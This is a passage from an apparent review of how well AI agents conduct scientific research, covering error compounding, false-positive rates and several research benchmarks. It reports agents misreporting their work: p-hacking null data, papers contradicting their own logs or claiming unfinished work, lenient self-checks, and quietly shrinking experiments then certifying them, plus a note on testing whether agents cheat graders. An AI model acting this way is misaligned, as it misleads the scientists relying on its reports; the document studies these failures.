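Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a run can last. For a success rate s and a step accuracy p, the number is about ln(s) / ln(p). For an even chance of success, a step accuracy of 0.99 allows about 69 steps and 0.999 allows about 693, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this by dividing a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Much research is harder to divide this way, because nobody can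 immediately tell whether a choice of hypothesis is right or wrong.

Real errors are not independent, which can make a run more reliable than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks predicted that models would complete 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, excluding two groups of chains that models almost never completed. One likely reason is that a model that handles the start of a chain correctly tends to handle the rest correctly too. If every run were either right throughout or wrong throughout, the success rate would stay at p however long the runs were. The other likely reason is that the grading covered only the final answer and the earlier steps it depended on. There is less room for error in research, where a mistake halfway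 through can invalidate a paper whose final steps are faultless.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum, gave them the plan and all the numbers, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models became less accurate on their next steps as the number of wrong answers grew, and larger models were no better. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. But reasoning may not help if the error is in a file that every later stage relies on, such as a wrongly merged dataset.

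*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their errors in successful runs.

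The same researchers use an invented example to show how much catching errors helps. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an error in place has a 5% chance of ruining the run. If errors are never removed, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% survive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that the assumption that errors compound independently is a useful baseline but not an established law. It predicts that runs will end either well or very badly, and finds that nobody can yet reliably tell in advance which.

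The 80% catch rate in the twelve-step illustration is optimistic if the checker tends to miss the same errors that the agent makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even when they weren't told which model had written them. If shared errors cut the catch rate to 30%, the run's probability of success falls from 0.89 to 0.65. If the checker catches 80% of errors but also spoils 2% of the correct steps, the probability is 0.70.

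A different model makes a somewhat better checker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects identified by two reviewers overlapped by 52.2% when both reviewers were the same model and by 37% to 46% when they were different models.

### The best of many runs

An agent can also reach a false result without making any error. Let α be the significance level, the probability that a test reports an effect when none exists. If an agent makes m independent runs and there is no effect to find, the probability that at least one run looks significant is

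1 − (1 − α)^m

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive in m independent runs is 1 − (1 − α)^m, which is about 64% for 20 runs at the usual α of 0.05. Runs on the same data are rarely independent, so m should be the effective number of separate attempts, which is usually smaller than the number of runs.

An agent can report a false finding without intending to mislead anyone. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give the example of an agent that studies how a higher minimum wage affects employment. It looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger change among teenagers, and tests that group. The test would be valid if someone had chosen teenagers in advance. But the agent chose them because of a difference that chance may have produced, then tested them on the same data. When the economists asked four leading agents for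 a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Picking the best of 15 independent tests would produce one 54% of the time.

Repeated attempts at an analysis are now very cheap. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A reader who sees only the chosen model can't correct for the other 99.

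### How many positive findings are true

The share of significant results that are true depends on how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with, as well as on the significance level, as Ioannidis (2005) showed for medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. A significance level of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of significant results are true.

Let R be the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one. Let power be the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. For each false hypothesis there are R true ones, which produce power × R positive results on average. The false hypothesis produces α positive results. The share of positive results that are true is therefore

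(power × R) / (power × R + α)

Suppose power is 0.8 and α is 0.05. If R is 0.25, or one true hypothesis for every four false ones, the share of positive results that are true is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. If R is 0.01, the share is 0.008 / 0.058, or about 14%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler form in which a positive result multiplies the prior odds by power / α, which is 16 here.

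Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept that false claims are more common than many people suspect. They object that no study can provide more than modest evidence under Ioannidis's model, which makes his conclusion partly circular. The simple formula has a similar weakness because it treats every result below the threshold alike. At an α of 0.05, no result can multiply the odds by more than 20, however strong the data. The percentages are averages over all positive results, and a particular finding may deserve much more confidence.

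The formula matters for AI labs because R depends on who chooses the hypotheses and what each one costs to test. A researcher with time for 50 tests will pick the most promising ideas. Agents can go on to test thousands of less promising ones. In this invented example, power and α stay the same:

| Hypotheses | Tested | Actually true | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
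|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by a researcher (R = 0.25) | 50 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Added by agents (R = 0.01) | 5,050 | 50 | 40 | 250 | 14% |
| Together | 5,100 | 60 | 48 | 252 | 16% |

The agents have made six times as many true findings available, but mixed them with 252 false ones. With a stricter α of 0.001, the share of their findings that are true would rise from 14% to 89% if power stayed at 0.8, which would require more data or larger effects.

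Reporting only the best of several results makes a positive finding less likely to be true. Ioannidis also calculates this effect when several teams test the same hypothesis and at least one reports a positive result. The same formula applies to one agent that makes 20 independent runs and reports the best. Even for the researcher's well-chosen hypotheses, this lowers the share of positive results that are true from 80% to 28%.

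The problem can also grow over time. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, keeps those a verifier accepts, and learns from them. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 candidates are invalid, and the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of those, or 10, while accepting 90% of valid ones. When 100 of the 1,000 are valid and new, the system adds 90 genuine discoveries. Once the easy discoveries run out and only 10 are valid and new, it adds nine, fewer than the 10 false ones, even though the verifier has become no worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap. It is particularly dangerous when a system stores its conclusions, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, later runs may treat a stored false result as established.

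Readers can't rely on how convincing a paper is to tell whether its findings are true. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that a convincing result is evidence only if a false one would have been less likely to convince. Its example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. Looking realistic then multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is instead to identify the correct picture out of 100, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, so passing multiplies the odds by 90. Better writing and figures make an agent's paper more convincing whether or not its finding is true.

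### When checking is the limit

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine, much as Bisht and colleagues contrast proofs with new materials. In mathematics and program search, checks are often instant and almost free, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that pass. Such systems have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so an AI scientist must learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback. The review leaves the choice of experiments to scientists.

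The false-finding formula helps explain the contrast. A sound proof checker has an α of practically zero, so almost everything it accepts is correct even if R is tiny, and bad candidates waste only computing time. With an α of 0.05, some bad candidates get through and someone has to remove them later.

Suppose a decisive laboratory experiment costs $5,000. If 80% of the positive results being checked are true, the laboratory spends an average of $6,250 for each true finding. If 14% are true, it spends about $36,000. Generating the hypotheses for free doesn't lower either figure. A laboratory that can run 30 such experiments a year would need ten years to check the 300 positive results in the table. Many real experiments are not decisive. If an experiment detects 80% of true effects but also passes 20% of false ones, a result with a 14% chance of being true would have only a 39% chance after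 passing.

Research done entirely on computers can also have this problem. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) compares writing software with analysing data. When an agent writes a program, tests reject the wrong versions, so each attempt narrows the possibilities. When it reanalyses a fixed dataset, each attempt may produce another plausible explanation, and there are no new measurements to rule any out. Simulation falls between the two, because an agent can easily check that a simulation runs correctly but can't as easily check that it matches the real world.

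Existing systems fit this pattern. Ding and colleagues found only nine that complete the full cycle of discovery, and seven of them rely on a mechanical or executable check. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that did not use an LLM, had outside confirmation of its results from physical experiments.

Checking also takes more total work than a single check suggests. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it.

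### Whether agents can do the checking

One reply is that agents also make checking easier. Fa and Culjak agree that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily. They want every claim to come with the best attempt to refute it.

Replication can greatly raise the probability that a positive finding is true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's model to repeated positive results. In the illustration with R at 0.01, one positive study gives a 14% chance that the hypothesis is true. A second independent positive study raises it to 72%, and a third to 98%. These increases hold only if the studies have enough power and researchers also report negative results.

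Agents can already do some of this work cheaply. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used them to test how far the results of ten published studies depended on the choice of analysis. Each assessment cost $28 to $96 and took two to five hours of agent time, though the researchers caution against treating the results as automated verdicts. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to disprove a hypothesis while limiting false positives. It matched PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it works only with existing databases.

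An agent can also be reset and made to choose its analysis again, which is nearly impossible with a researcher, who can't forget the first result. Gunsilius and colleagues do this with different subsamples of the data and count how often the agent chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable. They use this to correct the reported significance, and in simulations the false-positive rate fell to nearly 5%. The correction requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a more direct test, in which the whole procedure is run on data where the effect is absent to see how often it still produces a convincing result.

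These checks can expose a bad analysis, but they can't replace new data. As Kamitani and Shirakawa explain, processing can't add information about the world to measurements already taken. If 20 agents reanalyse one survey and agree, their shared result may still be due to sampling error, so their agreement doesn't count as multiple replications in Moonesinghe's formula. Agents can replicate a simulation by rerunning it with new random seeds, but replicating a clinical finding requires new patients.

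A failed replication is also hard to interpret if the agent isn't good at replicating, because the paper may be wrong, it may leave out a necessary detail, or the agent may have made a mistake. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test on machine-learning papers, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, but only 12% of those without code. Training can improve this skill. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* reports that Faraday, after practising on figures from published papers, scored 6% to 8% higher than two leading coding agents, according to an AI judge.

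Fa and Culjak expect the gap between generating and checking to be temporary, because agents with automated laboratories will be able to run the experiments that decide between explanations. Such laboratories would supply the new measurements that reanalysis lacks and could reduce the labour each experiment needs, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

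## Tests with a score or a known answer

To replace illustrative error rates with real ones, researchers need tasks on which they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Tasks that people have already solved are the easiest to grade, because each comes with a metric, a reference solution or a published result for judging the agent's output. Anyone can repeat the grading, and every agent gets the same task.

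Graders can, for example, score a program that forecasts hospital admissions by holding back the most recent weeks of data and measuring the error in its predictions for those weeks. An agent can change the program, measure the error on older weeks and keep the changes that help. How well the agent writes its report does not affect the score. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) poses open problems that have to be judged in a different way.

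### Improving a working program

The Research Entrance Exam (REE) contains 100 problems from 23 domains in five broad areas of science. According to Xuan (2026), every problem comes from active research, and experts in the field reviewed each one.

An agent starts with a working program that could be improved. It has up to 12 hours to edit or replace the program and can test its changes on development data. Its final score comes from separate test cases that it never sees. REE puts this score on the same scale as the score of an established expert solution, evaluated under comparable conditions. The agent wins the problem if its score is higher.

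Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, with wins in all five areas. On average, both agents overtook the expert solution within the first two hours. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), the other two agents also won more often than they lost. GLM-5.3 won 67 problems and Grok 4.7 won 61. Opus 5.5 won 72 problems by more than five points, so few of its wins were narrow. Each agent tried each problem only once, and a gap of five problems in 100 is too small to rank the top two, but chance can't explain why both won so many.

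Xuan found that the best solutions mostly adapted an established method to the problem or combined several such methods. Much applied research does the same. A clear score helps this kind of work most, because the agent learns within minutes whether a change was an improvement. The agent also had 12 hours to fit its program to one problem, while an established method usually has to work on many datasets. An expert with the same time and feedback might be much harder to beat.

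Google has built a research tool called ERA around this kind of task. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) announced its publication in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist supplies a well-defined problem and a way to score solutions. Google's Gemini model writes programs that attempt the problem, and ERA improves them with a tree search like The AI Scientist's. ERA uses the scores to choose which program to build on next, whereas The AI Scientist uses a language model.

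Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* explains that the search goes through thousands of programs. The published code, *ERA*, uses an "upper confidence bound" rule to choose the next program to build on. Such rules favour options with high scores but add a bonus for those seldom tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

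ERA's developers tested it on six benchmarks from different fields. Aygun and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, report that ERA found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a demanding baseline because it pools many teams' work.

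ERA reached expert level when it explored and combined research ideas from outside sources. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says these ideas can come from papers or textbooks. ERA's results therefore depend on ideas that scientists had already published, which resembles what happened in REE. The winning program is also the best of thousands, so its score will tend to overstate its performance if the search used the same data that the score is based on. REE's hidden test cases guard against this.

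A final score also leaves out how many attempts it took. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, propose to average the best score so far over the whole budget:

average = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

Here N is the number of evaluations allowed, and R(n) is the best score after n of them. Suppose two systems are each allowed 500 evaluations and both end with a score of 0.5. One jumps straight to that score after 50 evaluations and the other after 450, so their averages of R(n) are about 0.45 and 0.05. If each evaluation were a laboratory experiment costing $5,000, the first system would reach its result for $250,000 and the second for $2.25 million.

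Yang and Cao compared four ways of searching on 12 tasks in which a model had to improve a program, and no method was the most efficient on all of them. Beam search, which keeps developing the current best candidates, often improved fastest at first. Evolutionary search, which maintains a varied population, did best where edits often crashed the program. A system such as ERA can make thousands of attempts because each one is only a computer run, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would do on problems where every attempt needs a new experiment.

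### Carrying out a scientist's workflow

Terminal-Bench-Science is a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University. Its tasks are workflows that scientists contribute from their own research. In one, the agent must classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using satellite images and an expert's written protocol. In another, it must produce a machine-checkable proof of part of a theorem. The agent's output must pass tests written for the task, but it doesn't have to beat anyone else's result.

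The first release, version 0.1, came out in August 2026 with 70 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 did best, resolving 30% of its attempts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. Two models released in September scored far higher on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, according to the leaderboard on the *Terminal-Bench-Science* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark.

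Part of this jump may come from how the team chose the tasks. Scientists proposed 920, and only 70 were released. According to Terminal-Bench, reviewers rejected tasks that leading systems could already solve easily and calibrated the difficulty against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were therefore selected partly because those two models struggled with them, which put them at a disadvantage against later models. But Claude Fable 5.1, also released in September, reached only 40%, so being newer was not enough to produce the jump. Because of how the tasks were selected, the 30% score at release is not an estimate of how much scientific computing agents could do.

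GPT-6 Astra resolved 80.4% of its attempts in the mathematical sciences, 59.6% in the life sciences and 58.8% in the physical sciences. These differences are rough because each field had so few tasks.

The review process also deals with a problem from the previous sections, in which an agent raises its score by changing the test. The benchmark keeps the grading environment separate from the agent's workspace. Before accepting a task, reviewers run an agent that tries to cheat, to see whether it can pass the tests by taking a shortcut.

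### Rediscovering a published result

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in ten domains, which experts built from published papers. The agent receives a question, related papers and raw data, but no starter program or score to improve. It must return code, results and a full report. The experts wrote each task's rubric from the target paper, which the agent does not receive.

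One task concerns ultralight bosons, hypothetical particles that would draw energy from a spinning black hole and slow it down, a process called superradiance. A black hole that still spins fast is therefore evidence against bosons of certain masses. The agent gets 10,000 samples for one black hole and 1,838 for another. Each sample is a combination of mass and spin that fits the observations. The rubric asks for three things:

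1. The agent must read in the samples and summarise the mass and spin of each black hole. This carries a weight of 0.20.
2. For each possible boson mass, it must work out which combinations of mass and spin superradiance would rule out, and how many of the samples fall among them. Repeating this over a range of boson masses gives an exclusion curve. This carries a weight of 0.30.
3. It must use the curve to set upper limits on how strongly the bosons can interact with one another.

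An agent could replace the thousands of samples with one average mass and spin and still get a tidy curve. But the curve would not reflect the uncertainty in the measurements, and the task requires a method that uses the full range. The mistake would carry over into the third step, with no intermediate score to reveal it.

A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the target paper's, and a higher score means it is better. If the weights add up to one, a report that scored 50 on the first item and 10 on everything else would get 18. The seven research agents scored close to this, and Claude Code had the highest average, at 21.5. Taking the best agent for each task raised the average only to 24.6, so the other agents rarely succeeded where Claude Code failed.

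The most common failures were using a different experimental protocol from the paper's, presenting evidence that didn't match, and leaving out the scientific core of the work. Leaving out the core is plainly a failure, but a different protocol isn't necessarily worse. *ResearchClawBench* treats the paper as a human reference study, not as the only correct answer, but its rubrics come from the paper's results, so some valid alternatives may lose points.

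Hiding the paper from the agent doesn't remove it from the internet or from a model's training data. Any leak would tend to raise scores, so low scores are more trustworthy here than high ones would be.

### Choosing the next experiment

Real, unpublished laboratory records avoid this problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from such records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do. The agent sees the records that existed then and must commit to the next step. Grading uses 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

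GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus 5.5 took 35. The agents were better at reading evidence than at acting on it, meeting 47% of the criteria for identifying something and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them also strongly activated a signalling pathway called NF-κB. Nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. In another task, the agents had to choose conditions for cutting DNA into fragments. All five picked the condition with the larger typical fragment, overlooking a broad tail in the plot that showed a lot of DNA was still uncut. The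 laboratory had picked the condition with the clean result.

Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had and did not state the answer. Astra got all five decisions right:

| Task | Score before the hint | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on the compounds | 20% | 75% |
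| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence about DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Conditions for cutting DNA | 35% | 40% |

Astra tried each task only once with a hint, on decisions it had previously failed, so some of the improvement could be luck on a second try, but five successes out of five are unlikely to be luck alone. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right, though the hints gave more than a reminder. For the compounds, the hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlation. The task was testing whether Astra could judge for itself that this distinction mattered most, and the person who wrote the hint already knew what the laboratory had done. These results are good evidence that a scientist can steer an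 agent with very little effort if the scientist sees where the agent is going wrong.

A second agent may not catch the first one's mistakes. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, or 45%. If they had failed independently and all criteria were equally hard, the share failed by all five would have been about 15%. Part of the gap is surely because some criteria are harder than others, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that models tend to make the same mistakes.

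LabBench has its own limits. Biologists verified every task, but a laboratory's decision can be reasonable without being the only good one. Its developers also reworked tasks that an agent passed too easily, which lowers the scores. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits if the gap looks large.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Someone who saw only the headline numbers might conclude that agents are better than experts at research, or that they can barely do it.

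| Test | What the agent gets | What stays hidden | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REE | A working program and development data | The final test cases | Problems on which the agent beats an expert solution | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | A defined task from a scientist's work | The grading environment | Attempts that resolve the task | 68.1% |
| LabBench | Laboratory records up to a decision | The laboratory's interpretation and decision | Criteria met | 40.8% |
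| *ResearchClawBench* | A question, related papers and raw data | The published paper | Quality relative to the paper, where 50 is a match | 21.5 |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. An agent in REE can measure every change, so it loses a few minutes on a bad idea. In the black-hole task the agent gets no signal that its curve is wrong, and in LabBench it has one chance to decide. Agents score high on tasks where somebody has already turned the scientific question into a number.

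Scores also depend on whether a test gives partial credit. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time averages 90% with partial credit but completes the whole task only 35% of the time. Edison Scientific uses partial credit in BixBench3, which compares an agent's outputs, such as tables of gene activity, with those of a published study. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.480 on BixBench3 and GPT-6 Astra 0.492, but Astra resolved three times as many attempts as Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science. Neither test measures the true improvement, because the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science were selected to be hard for Sol, the older model, and BixBench3 may give both models credit for the same easy parts.

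The tests also use different expert baselines. In REE, a narrow win over an established method counts as much as a large one. To score 50 on *ResearchClawBench*, an agent must match a whole published study, including its analysis and reasoning. LabBench compares agents with people who knew their own laboratory and may have had reasons they never recorded.

Finally, the tests used different generations of models. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model that *ResearchClawBench* tested in its own simple harness, averaged 20.7. On Terminal-Bench-Science, its successor, Opus 4.8, resolved 10.5% of attempts, and Opus 5.5 later resolved 63.3%. The score of 21.5 is therefore out of date as a measure of what current agents can do, and comparing it with the 86% means comparing different agents.

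### Choosing questions and recognising failure

In all these tests, people chose the question, decided which data were relevant and defined success. Terminal-Bench-Science aims for agents to carry out demanding workflows so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. It includes only tasks that reviewers can verify, which favours problems with a clear test. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI will pull science towards goals that can be measured with a number, and benchmarks of this kind can't show whether an agent would resist that pull.

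Failure is easier to recognise in REE than in ordinary research, because the agent can see from a falling score that a change was bad. In ordinary research, a disappointing result may mean that the hypothesis is false, the code has a bug or the dataset is too small, and the researcher has to work out which. An agent in REE also gets no credit for concluding that the metric is misleading or that the problem isn't worth 12 hours.

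Some scored tests examine part of this skill. In one Terminal-Bench-Science task, the agent must find where a cosmological model goes wrong, but it is told that there is an error to find. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) goes further and tests whether agents notice that the physics in a simulator they have been given is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing mechanism in 35% of episodes at its default setting. This rose to 65% with more reasoning, and to 92% and 93% at the two highest settings.

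Long reasoning was not enough by itself. Qwen3.8 wrote about as much at its default setting as Opus 5.5 did at its highest, yet its answers covered the true value in only 38% of the cases with faulty physics. Opus 5.5 recovered by choosing which existing data to trust and reporting its uncertainty honestly. GPT-6 Astra instead designed experiments whose data the simulator could still fit.

These results suggest that the best agents can often detect a wrong assumption if they have enough time to reason. But the test's designers could grade the answers because they had planted the fault and knew the true value. When an agent studies an open question, there may be several faults or none, and a scientist has to examine the work to find out whether the agent missed one.

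## Open questions judged by the scientists who posed them

The test closest to the proposal is to give agents a question with no published answer and ask whether the result would satisfy a scientist who wants to know the answer. There is no score to raise, so the scientist can either say in advance what a good answer must contain or read the finished paper and judge it.

### Fifteen directions from ten scientists

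Lee and colleagues took the first approach and recruited ten scientists, most with current or past posts at US Department of Energy laboratories. Each started from their own papers and proposed follow-ups that would merit publication if done well and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. This produced 15 directions in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields, all of which an agent could pursue using only code.

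About half of the directions have no single number to improve. In one, the question is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In another, the question is where a theory of crossing laser beams stops matching detailed simulations, and which of its assumptions fails first. Before running anything, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

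The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a specification that states what must stay fixed, what the agent may change, which files it must hand in and what counts as success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The specification states every condition in the rubrics, so an agent can't fail because of a hidden requirement. It also gives the agent much more than a goal, and in that respect the test is easier than the full proposal.

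Agents had internet access and no time limit, and for six of the directions they could use eight high-end graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the harness relaunched it up to five times to review and improve its work.

Each paper then had to pass three gates:

1. Integrity: the paper must describe the work honestly. For example, every number must trace back to a log.
2. Completeness: the required files and records must be there.
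3. Sufficiency: the work must meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 papers. None passed all three gates or met every condition for success. Of the 21 that passed the integrity gate, only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many papers met at least 90% of the criteria at each gate. The table gives each agent's count out of 15.

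| Agent | Integrity, every criterion | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge, an LLM called GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. A paper met a criterion only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three papers on their own direction without knowing which agent had written them. The judge's grades matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met the direction. Averaged over the directions, the grades also matched 80% of the major weaknesses the scientists named and 69% of their comments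 on quality and impact, counting only those the rubrics covered.

This supports the finding that the papers fell short, but 41 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks. The scientists' remarks were counted as criticisms, and an overly strict judge would also have agreed with them. The check also included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own work in the main results. Models tend to grade their own mistakes leniently, so its 11 passes are less certain than the other agents' failures.

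### How the papers failed

Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity gate, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these problems. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. *Into the Unknown* has since prompted a closer study of the numbers, *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which focuses on misattribution.

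Failures at the other two gates were even more common. In 128 of the 135 papers, required files or records were missing or inadequate, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. The judge found unmet method or protocol requirements in 120 papers, inadequate analysis in 104, and missed scientific targets in 83.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the audits, and three of the researchers checked every label and settled their disagreements by discussion. They looked for three behaviours:

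| Behaviour | Runs | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient self-checking | 58 | Treats a limited check as proof that the whole task is done |
| Too little backtracking | 34 | Notices an unmet requirement, then reports it or works around it instead of fixing it |
| Reducing the scope | 21 | Replaces required work with something smaller or easier |

All six runs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 64 runs used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two newest agents, so the counts don't show how often those two check their own work leniently.

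Claude Fable 5 made a typical checking mistake by comparing its finished experiments with the wrong list. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two settings, n = 6 and n = 7, but its launch program included them only at n = 7. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, and gave it the launch program's list instead of the original plan. This checker reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although the four experiments at n = 6 had never been scheduled. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

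The agent's check no longer tested the results against its plan, even though planning, automating the work and verifying the result had each looked responsible. A checker built from the plan, or a person comparing the plan with the results, would have found the gap at once.

Agents also reduced the scope of their experiments when nothing forced them to. GLM-5.3 had no deadline and had read that its experiments on colour images needed 64 filters. After estimating that six runs would take 30 hours, it used 16 filters on fewer and smaller images. It then certified the required experiment based on the success of the smaller one.

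GPT-5.6 Sol also had the backtracking problem but reported its results more honestly. Its new method for modelling the forces between atoms did better than the baseline in one comparison but worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed its target for data efficiency and did worse on all three additional metals. The agent then based the paper on these results. The paper would not mislead a reader, but the scientist did not get the better method they had asked for.

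More time would probably not have fixed this. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different directions and found that longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

### Two papers judged by their original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the scientists who wrote the paper review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up their findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

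The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can describe an LLM's personality traits as positions in a space and control them by changing the model's weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The goal was a detector that could look inside such a model and raise an alarm when new data had made it less accurate, before anyone knew the right answers.

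Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, processors for experiments and full web access. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to add the sixth day and to ask for a more readable draft.

The scientists who posed the questions rejected both papers. The paper on personality scored 2 out of 6, and the one on the detector scored 1, the lowest possible score.

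The detector paper's experiments were sound, but its conclusion went beyond them. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could beat methods that don't use the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

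In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular. He did find it significant that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving seriously misaligned answers.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five weaknesses:

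1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, relying on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
3. They did not backtrack far enough. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, with 110 hours left before the original deadline.
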